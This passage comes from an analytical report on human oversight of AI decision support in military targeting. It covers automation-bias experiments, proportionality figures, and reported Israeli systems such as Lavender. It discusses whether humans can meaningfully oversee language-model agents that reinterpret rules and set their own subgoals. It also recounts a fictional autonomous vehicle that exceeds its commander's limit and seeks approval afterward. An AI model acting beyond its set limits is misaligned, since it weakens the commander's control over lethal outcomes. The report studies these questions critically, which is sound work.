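Extra time helps only if the reviewer has something to check the nomination against. If software nominates a building because a database lists it as a barracks, a reviewer who opens the same database will see the same listing. An independent check requires evidence the system did not use, such as a new photograph or a conversation with somebody who knows the street.

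In 2026 a US strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people, most of them students. According to Marijan, later reporting suggests that the cause was more likely outdated intelligence than target selection by AI, which many people had suspected. If so, a reviewer who checked the nomination against the same outdated intelligence would have found nothing wrong, whether a person or a program had proposed the target.

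Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of every 1,000 target folders contain an outdated record of what a building is. A reviewer who only compares each nomination with its folder will catch none of the 20, however carefully they read. A second reviewer who signs off after reading the same folders will also miss them all. If reviewers also checked a recent image of each building, and those images revealed the change four times out of five, they would catch 16.

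### Turning proportionality into numbers

A commander also has to judge whether an attack is proportionate. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law gives no figure for "excessive", and civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit.

Dorsey argues that militaries have spent decades moving towards calculation. In Vietnam, the United States scored hamlets on how far the government controlled them, but people manipulated the data and the scores did not reflect conditions on the ground. Later tools estimated the civilian deaths a strike would cause. US forces then adopted the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. It was reportedly thirty in some operations and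 zero in others. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018, but Dorsey thinks they still influence US and allied practice.

Formally, the cut-off decided only who had to approve a strike. Dorsey worries about anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their later judgements towards it. Suppose the cut-off is 15 and the software predicts 12 deaths. The commander should ask whether 12 deaths would be excessive for this target. If the target is a low-ranking fighter, even two might be. But the commander may instead ask only whether 12 is less than 15, which is much easier.

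Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, observe that proportionality reasoning and AI decision support both build on cost-benefit analysis, and both encourage people to turn the world into data. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023) reports that the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock concludes that current systems cannot make the contextual and qualitative judgements that proportionality requires.

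Numbers can still help a commander, who would otherwise have to guess how many people live in a building. A cut-off of zero can also protect civilians, because it sends every risky strike to a senior officer. Newer tools may use more information than older ones. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes machine-learning tools that combine urban density with the location of critical infrastructure. Such a tool might help a planner foresee that bombing a power station would also cut off a hospital's water.

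Even with a very good estimate, somebody must still decide whether the harm would be excessive. Dorsey's history shows that militaries have relied on such estimates. She also claims that the numbers distort commanders' legal judgement, which is plausible, but her evidence is mostly general findings in psychology rather than studies of commanders making these decisions.

### Many people and many tools

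After a bad strike, there may be no good answer to the question of who made the decision, according to Bode (2025) in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. She defines human agency as the capacity to decide and act, and argues that the use of AI produces "distributed agency", which people and machines share. Ekelhof described control as "distributed" among the members of a targeting organisation. Bode also includes the tools they use, because working with them changes what people notice and how they choose.

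She therefore rejects a common military view that people should do what they do best and machines should do the rest. Handing a task to a machine can create new weaknesses in the people who work with it. A person who only has to watch for rare failures, for example, finds it hard to stay alert.

Suppose the truck was carrying olives. Months earlier, a developer had set the minimum score for a detection. Matching software linked an intercepted call to the wrong vehicle, and a language model dropped the word "possibly" from its summary. An analyst nominated the truck as a target, a lawyer found the file in order, and a commander approved the strike. Each step could seem minor or reasonable, but nobody weighed all the evidence about what the truck was carrying.

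The commander would probably get the blame. Bode describes this using the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone". A person absorbs the blame for a process they had little influence over, as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

Distributed agency is a way of describing the problem, but Bode does not measure how far agency has shifted in any headquarters. She recommends that militaries measure the shift themselves by placing each practice on a spectrum from mostly human to mostly machine. She suggests that a shift towards machines may be less worrying in data processing than in target nomination, but that is doubtful if the processed data largely determine the nominations.

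### Losing the skill

Knowing how to nominate targets well helps analysts catch bad nominations. If software does this work for long enough, experienced analysts fall out of practice and new ones never learn. Dorsey cites a medical study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. A similar decline among analysts would weaken their reviews even if they had plenty of time and fresh evidence. They would also struggle to do the work themselves if an enemy disrupted the software.

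Some lost skills do not matter. Wood points out that GPS spared bomber crews the work of finding targets with maps and compasses. An analyst who can no longer watch drone video for sixteen hours has not lost much either. Losing the ability to tell whether the men in the video are loading weapons or furniture would be more serious, because somebody needs that skill to check the software's output.

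### Davidovic's argument

All of these problems come in degrees, and a military could reduce them with better screens, more time or more training. Davidovic makes a stronger claim about language-model agents. Davidovic argues that when agents carry out data fusion and intelligence analysis for lethal operations, human judgement in that part of the process stops having any real effect. Her argument runs as follows:

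1. Human judgement must be a key part of the explanation and the justification for what happened.
2. Data fusion and intelligence analysis are among the main reasons why forces hit one target and not another.
3. When agents do this work, initiative and interpretation move from people to the agents.
4. Human judgement in that part of the process therefore no longer explains or justifies the outcome.
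5. So this use of agents is incompatible with "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the standard in the current UN negotiating text on autonomous weapons.

The first premise is deliberately minimal. It says that if someone asks in ordinary language why a strike happened, a human judgement should be among the first things we mention. People want human judgement in war for different reasons, including safety, human dignity and having someone to hold responsible, and Davidovic thinks all of these reasons require at least this much.

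To explain the third premise, she distinguishes two kinds of authority. Normative authority is the right and power to make choices that matter morally and legally. Epistemic authority is the right and duty to form the beliefs behind those choices. Agents take over some of both. For example, if an agent has a record of an earlier mission in which a tree's shade changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, it might go ahead with a lower confidence score without asking anyone. Programmers can write a rule about when the agent must ask, but a language model may still interpret that rule.

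The agent sets its own smaller goals, so it may also pursue something slightly different from what the commander intended. Its memory affects the result, so an observer who disagrees with it cannot easily tell whether the agent had better information or made a mistake.

The argument does not cover all military AI. Davidovic thinks human involvement can still improve the safety of narrower tools, such as programs that recognise objects to identify targets.

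### Three objections and her replies

One objection is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. International discussions already accept that some human control can come before deployment. Davidovic agrees that people need not decide at every step, but replies that their judgement can become too far removed from the outcome. Because the agent reworks its goals and draws on its memory, neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's could explain why it chose a particular truck. She acknowledges that how far is "too far" is one of the most important questions in the debate.

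In her 2022 essay, which seems at first to support the objection, Davidovic saw no significant moral difference between an operator who picks out one target and an operator who draws a box on a map and defines what counts as a target inside it, as long as the information is equally good. That is compatible with her later position if what matters is whether the human's definition still determines the result. She thinks it no longer does with an agent, but that depends on how much freedom the agent has. If a commander fixes the area, the permitted sources and the evidence required, those choices may still account for much of the outcome.

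Another objection is that people could oversee the agents while they work. Davidovic grants that true human oversight would satisfy some of those who insist on human judgement, but she doubts that it is possible. Agents process too much, and too unpredictably, for a person to follow in real time, so the overseers would need another AI system to help them. Their judgement would also differ from an analyst's, because they would assess whether the agent is performing as expected, not whether the truck is carrying weapons. Davidovic leaves open whether judging the agent's performance could be enough.

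*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that people can judge the system itself, even when they cannot see how it works. A commander might know that a detector does badly after heavy rain, or that nobody tested it during a harvest. Either would be a good reason to distrust a target nominated in those conditions, and could be the main reason a strike did not go ahead.

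The same work points out that a targeting system can correctly identify an enemy fighter and still miss reasons not to attack. A well-known example in philosophy is the naked soldier, who might be bathing in a river. The law generally allows the enemy to shoot him, but many soldiers would hesitate. A human commander can show that restraint only if they learn that the man is bathing, which they would not learn from an agent's summary that reads "one combatant, confirmed".

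The remaining objection is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was near the scene and that the accused owns the type of gun the killer used, but does not mention a video that gives the accused an alibi. The prosecutor brings a murder charge, and months later the accused turns out to be innocent. We would explain the mistake by what the officer left out, not by the fact that the prosecutor filed the papers.

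The analogy works well against the idea that a final signature is enough. But it does not show that agents are a special case, because a human analyst or an ordinary filter can also leave out the alibi. It also makes the prosecutor more passive than she has to be, since she could have asked where the accused was at the time. A commander who regularly asks such questions, and rejects nominations when the answers are poor, is part of the explanation for every strike that goes ahead.

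### A ban, or a different role for judgement

Davidovic considers two ways forward. The first is to ban language-model agents from data fusion and intelligence analysis in lethal operations. She thinks this is unrealistic because militaries and many industries are already adopting agents. But she thinks it is still worth asking whether a ban would be right in an ideal world, since the answer could affect how governments regulate agents in practice.

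Her other proposal is to rethink what human judgement is for, in four steps:

- Governments and militaries should stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard in places where it cannot work. She calls it "window dressing" there, and fears that it distracts from other protections.
- They should develop new ways of testing agents, including tests in realistic conditions and together with the people who will use them.
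- They should require stronger oversight mechanisms, among them fixed rules that no language model interprets.
- They should set limits on how remote human judgement may be from the outcome, depending on why they want it in the first place.

As part of the last step, they would have to accept that some people will supervise agents that supervise other agents. Those people will need different training, and the military will need a different way of assigning responsibility.

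Davidovic's proposal is in tension with her conclusion that no military can justify using these agents for the foreseeable future. If she is right, better testing and oversight make their use less bad but still not acceptable. She acknowledges this and presents the four steps as the next best option if a ban cannot be achieved.

### Systems that extend the user's will

Wood believes people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can stop. In his view, this depends on whether the system extends its user's will or replaces it. He describes an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still deployed.

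If the weapon destroys the tanks in the chosen area, it has carried out the commander's decision. If it hits a bulldozer, the commander has taken a known risk, much like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from. Wood calls the system "will-extending" in both cases, but he requires users to be competent. They have to understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and limit its use accordingly.

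Wood calls decision support the archetype of a "will-offloading" system, even though it cannot destroy anything by itself. The user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the targets, the bystanders and the limits before launching it, but decision-support software often makes its recommendation before the user has thought about the case at all. In Wood's view, a person who simply defers to the software has stopped acting as an agent, even if they give every order to fire. He allows that good design and training can prevent this, and that some of these systems make people better judges.

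So Wood's view is only partly a reply to Davidovic. He defends control through limits that people set in advance, and he excludes weapons that learn while in use. An agent whose memory changes how it treats the next truck raises a similar difficulty, even if the underlying model stays the same. In his anti-tank example, Wood also assumes that the commander knows the area well, including where the tanks are and when the farmers go home. If that knowledge came from software that nobody questioned, the weapon would be extending a judgement that the commander had already left to the software.

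### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue for replacing the idea of control with that of command. In their view, "control" suggests close supervision, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine and fails when an enemy jams the radio link. They would instead extend mission command to machines. Under this philosophy, which goes back to the Prussian army and which many Western militaries profess, a commander explains what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and leaves the subordinate to work out how.

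Their one worked example is fictional. A soldier needs urgent surgery, but sending an aircraft is too dangerous, so the commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle. A medic loads the soldier onto the vehicle, which offers three routes to the field hospital. The commander picks a partly concealed one and asks the vehicle to report any change that would lengthen the journey by more than 5 percent. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle tries to report this but has no signal, so it takes the detour to save the soldier's life. When the message gets through, the commander approves the detour.

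Hepworth and colleagues claim that their idea applies to all military AI, but their example, a medical evacuation, is an unusually easy case. The commander knows who is wounded and where the hospital is, and will find out whether the soldier arrived. In target development, the facts are uncertain. If a commander orders an agent to find the truck that is carrying weapons, the agent's answer may be the commander's only evidence, and it may be impossible to check after the truck has burned. The vehicle in the story also went beyond its limits and got approval later. That seems sensible for an ambulance, but approval after a strike could not undo a mistaken killing.

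They also deny that autonomous systems create a gap in accountability, since a chain of human decisions always leads up to their use. This is a fair point about formal responsibility, but it does not answer Bode's concern that the responsible person may have had little real influence. The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, which is much stricter than Wood's definition. Their commander, who sets limits in advance and then lets the machine operate within them, exercises something very like control in Wood's sense.

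### Which premises are empirical

Davidovic's first premise sets a standard for what human judgement has to achieve. People can argue about whether that standard is right, but no experiment could settle the question. Her second and third premises are mostly factual.

Fusion and analysis probably explain some strikes more fully than others. If a bridge has been on a target list for years, the political decision to attack transport links may explain the strike better than any sensor data. If the target is a truck that a drone found an hour ago, the fused data may explain nearly everything. Investigators could study this by asking, for each past strike, which piece of information would have changed the target if it had been different.

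Whether the third premise holds depends on how militaries build their agents and how much freedom the agents have. Davidovic infers it from how agents work in general. An agent that may search only three databases, and must stop for approval after each search, would shift much less initiative away from people than the agents she describes. Her claim that people cannot oversee agents in real time is also empirical, as are Wood's claim that people defer to recommendations and Dorsey's worries about anchoring and lost skills.

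Researchers could also test whether the final approval makes a difference by giving several reviewers the same nominations, with some known mistakes mixed in, and measuring how much their lists of approved targets differ. Counting rejections would not be enough, because a reviewer who rejected a random tenth of the nominations would change which targets forces attack without judging any of them.

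## How well do people catch a machine's errors?

A person who reviews a machine's output can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and militaries have made both mistakes. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries killed three airmen on their own side in two accidents. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), both accidents began with errors in the system's tracking and identification, and crews were used to relying on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

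Psychologists call relying too much on a machine "automation bias" and relying on it too little "algorithm aversion". Automation bias includes missing things because the machine did not flag them. That error is harder to study, and recent military experiments have mostly tested whether people follow a machine's wrong advice.

### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 135 people through a simulated drone mission. In each of twelve rounds, participants watched eight grey images flash past, each for about two-thirds of a second. Four had an enemy symbol and four had a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

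A robot then agreed or disagreed with each participant's answer. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but they did not know that its advice was random. A second experiment repeated the task online with 423 people.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
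|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot disagreed in half of the rounds, so the loss over the whole mission was about half the loss shown in the table, which is still big for advice that contained no information. When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their answer, and their confidence in it rose by about 16 percentage points. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people changed their minds in 65 percent of disagreements even with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

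Participants were more likely to defer to the robot when they were unsure of their first answer. In the online experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, by 3.8 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. If that had been true, changing their answers would have been sensible. It was false, but they had little chance of finding out because nobody told them which answers were right. A robot that was right nine times in ten would have disagreed with a typical laboratory participant in about four of the twelve rounds. This one disagreed in six, and few people would notice the difference.

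Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real military targeting, and their participants had no relevant training. Because the symbol was gone, participants could check the robot's advice only against a fading memory. The experiment is therefore a better model of an officer who has only a summary and a score than of one who can order a new photograph.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

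Horowitz and Kahn gave people evidence they could check. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real ones, with either ten or seven seconds to answer.

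In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. How often they did so after AI advice depended partly on their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to people with a little knowledge being overconfident in it. The differences are modest, though, and these rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so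 what counted as middling knowledge then may be unusually low now.

People who were less skilled at the task were also more likely to follow the AI's suggestion to change their answer. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, in which cloud or another obstruction could completely hide one of the aircraft's features.

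Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the civilians.

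This is encouraging, but military training may not explain it. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in the practice round, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The cadets were also mostly men and took the survey three years after the civilians. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex and knowledge of AI. They could not adjust for the kind of person who gets into West Point, or for AI becoming part of daily life during those three years.

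Kahn and colleagues also report that both civilians and cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials they analysed, 1,592 for civilians and 516 for cadets, is close to the total number of easier rounds in which those groups would have received any AI advice. If so, the analysis includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer would count as rejecting correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

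Both aircraft experiments may overstate how well people would catch errors at work. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas a reviewer of nominations usually sees the machine's answer first. The advice was also wrong half the time, and an earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The remaining mistakes of an accurate targeting system could therefore be harder to catch.

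### Military personnel who distrusted the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to actual targeting. The researchers built a detailed replica of a decision support system used by a military and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The difference was especially clear when expected harm to civilians was high.

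The researchers found no automation bias. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes them as finding "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". The gap between the system and the human officers disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information about a recommendation. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars have repeated the fear of automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence, but he also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

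It is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to software. But it measured whether people were willing to approve strikes, not whether they could tell good nominations from bad ones. A person can trust software less than a human analyst and still trust it too much. Someone who becomes more willing to approve after seeing more detail may understand the case better or just feel reassured.

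*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions involving a moral dilemma, found similar suspicion. Participants received advice from either a robot or a human. One person in the robot group wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody in that group reported following the robot's advice blindly. But people's written reasons are weak evidence of how they decided, because someone who defers to a machine can usually find another reason for agreeing with it.

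These findings do not necessarily contradict those of Holbrook and colleagues. The people in the drone simulation could no longer see the evidence and believed that the robot was better than they were, whereas the cadets could check the aircraft themselves and were good at the task. This suggests that people resist wrong advice better when they have both the evidence and the skill to judge it, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to prove it.

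### What people and AI achieve together

Most research on human-AI teams is unrelated to war. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, whose participants included doctors, students and online workers. In almost all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing an AI's output.

To compare such different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual results vary. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

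In one set of experiments, AI alone was right 73 percent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. At identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, whereas people who are worse than the AI overrule it at the wrong moments. Across all the experiments, combining people and AI helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when they were worse.

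Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that newer systems worked better with people. Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests otherwise. It covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, which means a typical person with help outperformed about 70 percent of people without it. They again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35.

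AI agents did most of the work for the update, including finding the papers and extracting the figures. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each step. Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so the shortfall is based on far fewer results than the headline total. Still, two sets of studies with almost no overlap showed the same pattern.

This pattern is awkward for anyone who counts on human approval to make targeting more accurate. If software is better than its reviewers at recognising tanks, their corrections may add more errors than they remove. But averages like these usually treat every mistake as equally bad, and in targeting, attacking a family's car is far worse than missing a tank. A reviewer who prevents some of those attacks could be worth having even if overall accuracy falls.

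Older research on cockpits and control rooms compared different degrees of automation in 18 experiments. People generally did better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it failed outright and they had to take over. Performance suffered most when the system went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In targeting, this is roughly the step from describing a truck to ranking it as a target nomination. However, only six of the experiments compared systems that selected actions with systems that only analysed information. A breakdown is also easier to notice than a wrong nomination that looks like all the others.

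Expertise does not solve the problem either. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* tested more than 200 dermatologists and found that they relied only slightly less on wrong AI advice than on right advice. It also found that those who trusted the system more were better at accepting its good advice but worse at resisting its bad advice.

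### Explanations and confidence scores

Having the software explain its output is an obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation. The newer result is the better guide to current systems, but it comes from comparing experiments that also differed in many other ways.

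It is also an average over all of the AI's advice, right and wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and an explanation persuades people to accept ten more of its right answers and three more of its wrong ones. Their score goes up by seven, but they catch three fewer errors.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had human raters label material with different kinds of AI help or with none, and looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong. In those cases, when the AI showed its evidence, reasoning and verdict, raters' odds of answering correctly were about half what they were without help. A verdict with a confidence score cut the odds by about 30 percent. The drop was not statistically significant with the verdict alone, or with evidence but no verdict. But in some of those conditions it was nearly as large, so the experiment does not show that leaving out the verdict is safe.

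Language models can also write the explanation for another system's recommendation. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested this with people who had to predict somebody's income or whether an offender would commit another crime. In the first experiment, the added explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy or how often they followed wrong recommendations. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that a language model's fluent and possibly persuasive prose can make automation bias worse, so its explanations may be especially hard to resist.

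A label saying how well a system has been tested works like a confidence score for the whole system. In the aircraft experiments, people were more likely to follow an adviser described as having "extensive testing". Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials with such an adviser and 4.6 percent with one still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. It would be if the label were informative, but in the experiment the two advisers were wrong equally often. The cadets could not have known that, and nor could an officer who reads "extensively tested" on a screen without seeing the results.

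### Making people think, and training them

Some designers try to slow people down. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which "cognitive forcing functions" reduced overtrust. These features make people think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying them in life-and-death decisions.

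Results with language models are less promising. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think critically about a model's plan for a writing task. Few of the differences in how often people missed errors were statistically significant. Compared with no prompts, accuracy was slightly lower with prompts about the plan's assumptions and slightly higher with "what if" prompts.

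Some evidence suggests that training helps, but none of these experiments randomly assigned officers to be trained or left untrained. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians, and people who did well in practice were harder to sway. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who were bad at identifying aircraft used the AI's advice more accurately if they knew more about AI, with their success rate rising from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

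People who work with a biased system can learn to repeat its errors rather than catch them. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment in which people sorted images with help from a biased AI. After the researchers took the AI away, people kept making its mistakes, and even applied its bias to ambiguous images. An analyst who has spent a year with a targeting system may have picked up its biases too, which is a problem if that analyst is later supposed to check its output independently.

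The most promising result in the 2026 update is that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task than when both answered the same question. This too is only a correlation. In the 2024 analysis, just three experiments had split a task in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. For targeting, this result would favour having software find trucks and people work out what the trucks are doing, over having people approve or reject a finished nomination.

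### A worked example

Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on how many nominations a system makes and how many of them are wrong. As an invented example, suppose a system examines 10,000 candidates, such as vehicles and buildings, of which 1,000 are lawful targets. It correctly nominates 90 percent of the lawful targets, or 900, and wrongly nominates 5 percent of the other 9,000 candidates, or 450.

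The system's precision, the share of its nominations that are correct, is therefore 900 out of 1,350, or 67 percent. A third of its nominations are wrong, even though it flags only one in twenty of the candidates that are not lawful targets, because those candidates outnumber lawful targets nine to one.

Human reviewers then go through all 1,350 nominations. Suppose they wrongly reject 5 percent of the right ones, which leaves 855. If they have an independent check, such as a recent image, they stop 80 percent of the wrong ones and let 90 through. Then 9.5 percent of the approved targets are wrong.

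Suppose the reviewers see only the evidence that the system used, and stop just 20 percent of the wrong nominations. They let the other 360 through, and 30 percent of the approved targets are wrong. The reviewers have read every file and turned down 135 nominations, but the list they approve is only a little better than the one they received.

Odds show how much each step contributes. One candidate in ten is lawful, so the odds that a candidate is lawful start at 1 to 9. The system is 18 times as likely to flag a lawful target as any other candidate (90 percent against 5), which raises the odds to 2 to 1. Reviewers with an independent check approve 95 percent of correct nominations and 20 percent of wrong ones, which multiplies the odds by 4.75, to 9.5 to 1. Reviewers without one approve 95 percent of correct nominations and 80 percent of wrong ones, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2,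 to 2.4 to 1.

The 80 and 20 percent figures are assumptions, and none of the experiments above can supply the real ones for a targeting staff. The cadets stopped most of the wrong advice they received, but they could see the aircraft's features. Somebody would have to measure the rates for each system, kind of target and group of reviewers.

Reviewers need more than suspicion to catch a machine's errors. If they distrusted the software and rejected 40 percent of its nominations without being able to tell which were wrong, they would approve 540 right ones and 270 wrong ones. A third of the approved targets would still be wrong, as before the review. There would be fewer wrongful attacks only because there were fewer attacks overall. So a finding that soldiers approve fewer of a machine's recommendations does not show that they catch its errors.

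The reviewers also never see the 100 lawful targets that the system failed to flag, so they cannot correct those errors. The same is true of a hospital that the software did not mark as a protected place.

### Not enough minutes

If twenty reviewers divide 1,350 nominations among themselves and each works a twelve-hour shift without breaks, they have under 11 minutes for each nomination. That may be enough time to read a folder, but it is unlikely to be enough to request a new image, wait for it and study it.

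Suppose an independent check takes half an hour, so the reviewers can do 480 in a shift. Checking every nomination would take almost three shifts or nearly three times as many reviewers. If they check 480 at random and review the rest using only the system's evidence (assumed, for simplicity, to take no time), about 264 wrong nominations get through, and 24 percent of the approved targets are wrong. Most of the benefit of the independent check is lost.

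The staff could choose which nominations to check instead of picking them at random, for example by starting with those in crowded areas. But if they choose the ones to which the software gave low confidence scores, nobody will check the mistaken nominations with the highest scores.

### When lawful targets are rarer

The same system gives much worse results when fewer of the candidates are lawful targets. This could happen after forces have struck the obvious targets, or if a military widens its search from known bases to an entire city. Only the number of lawful targets changes in the table; the 10,000 candidates, the reviewers and all the error rates stay the same.

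| | 1,000 lawful targets | 300 lawful targets | 100 lawful targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right nominations | 900 | 270 | 90 |
| Wrong nominations | 450 | 485 | 495 |
| Precision | 67% | 36% | 15% |
| Wrong approvals, independent check | 9.5% | 27% | 54% |
| Wrong approvals, system's evidence only | 30% | 60% | 82% |
| Minutes per nomination | 10.7 | 19.1 | 24.6 |

With 100 lawful targets, more than half of the approved targets are wrong even with an independent check, and more than four in five are wrong without one. The reviewers are no worse at their job, and they have more than twice as long for each nomination as before. More of the approved targets are wrong because there are far more wrong nominations for every right one.

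A precision figure therefore means little without the share of lawful targets among the candidates. If developers tested this system on a collection in which half the candidates were lawful, its precision would be 95 percent. In a city with 100 lawful targets among 10,000 candidates, each nomination would have about a 15 percent chance of being right, but a commander who had seen the 95 percent figure might reasonably trust the next one.

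To bring the share of approvals that are wrong back to 9.5 percent with only 100 lawful targets, the reviewers would have to stop about 98 percent of the wrong nominations instead of 80 percent. Otherwise, the developers would have to cut the share of other candidates that the system wrongly flags from 5 percent to less than half a percent, without making it miss more lawful targets.

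## What is known of algorithmic targeting in Gaza and Iran?

No military has published real error rates to replace the invented ones in the worked example. Outsiders know about targeting software in recent wars mostly from officers who spoke to journalists anonymously, and from governments that describe the same systems in general terms. Three labels help to distinguish these kinds of evidence. A claim is documented if outsiders can check it, for instance against a satellite image, a recording or a court filing. It is officially stated if a government or a named official has said it on the record, which does not make it true. It is reported if it depends on sources whom journalists do not name.

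### What the Israeli systems reportedly do

Israel began bombing Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Much of what is public about Israel's targeting software comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who writes for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. His article *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023) drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. It described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets.

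Israel openly acknowledges the Gospel, which the military's website described in November 2023 as a system that gives its researchers recommendations through the "rapid and automatic extraction of intelligence". The stated aim was for the machine's recommendation to match a person's identification completely. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had already told an Israeli news site that the machine produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, and that the military attacked about half of them. Before that, he said, the staff produced 50 targets in Gaza a year.

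A complete match would not show whether the software had become as good as a careful analyst or analysts had stopped disagreeing with it.

Lavender nominates people as targets, instead of buildings. Abraham's account, *‘Lavender’* (2024), relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used such systems, so nearly all of what follows about Lavender is reported testimony. The officers described a program that learned what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched that pattern. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise someone's score. So could changing phones or addresses often, although the war displaced most of the population and made changes of address common.

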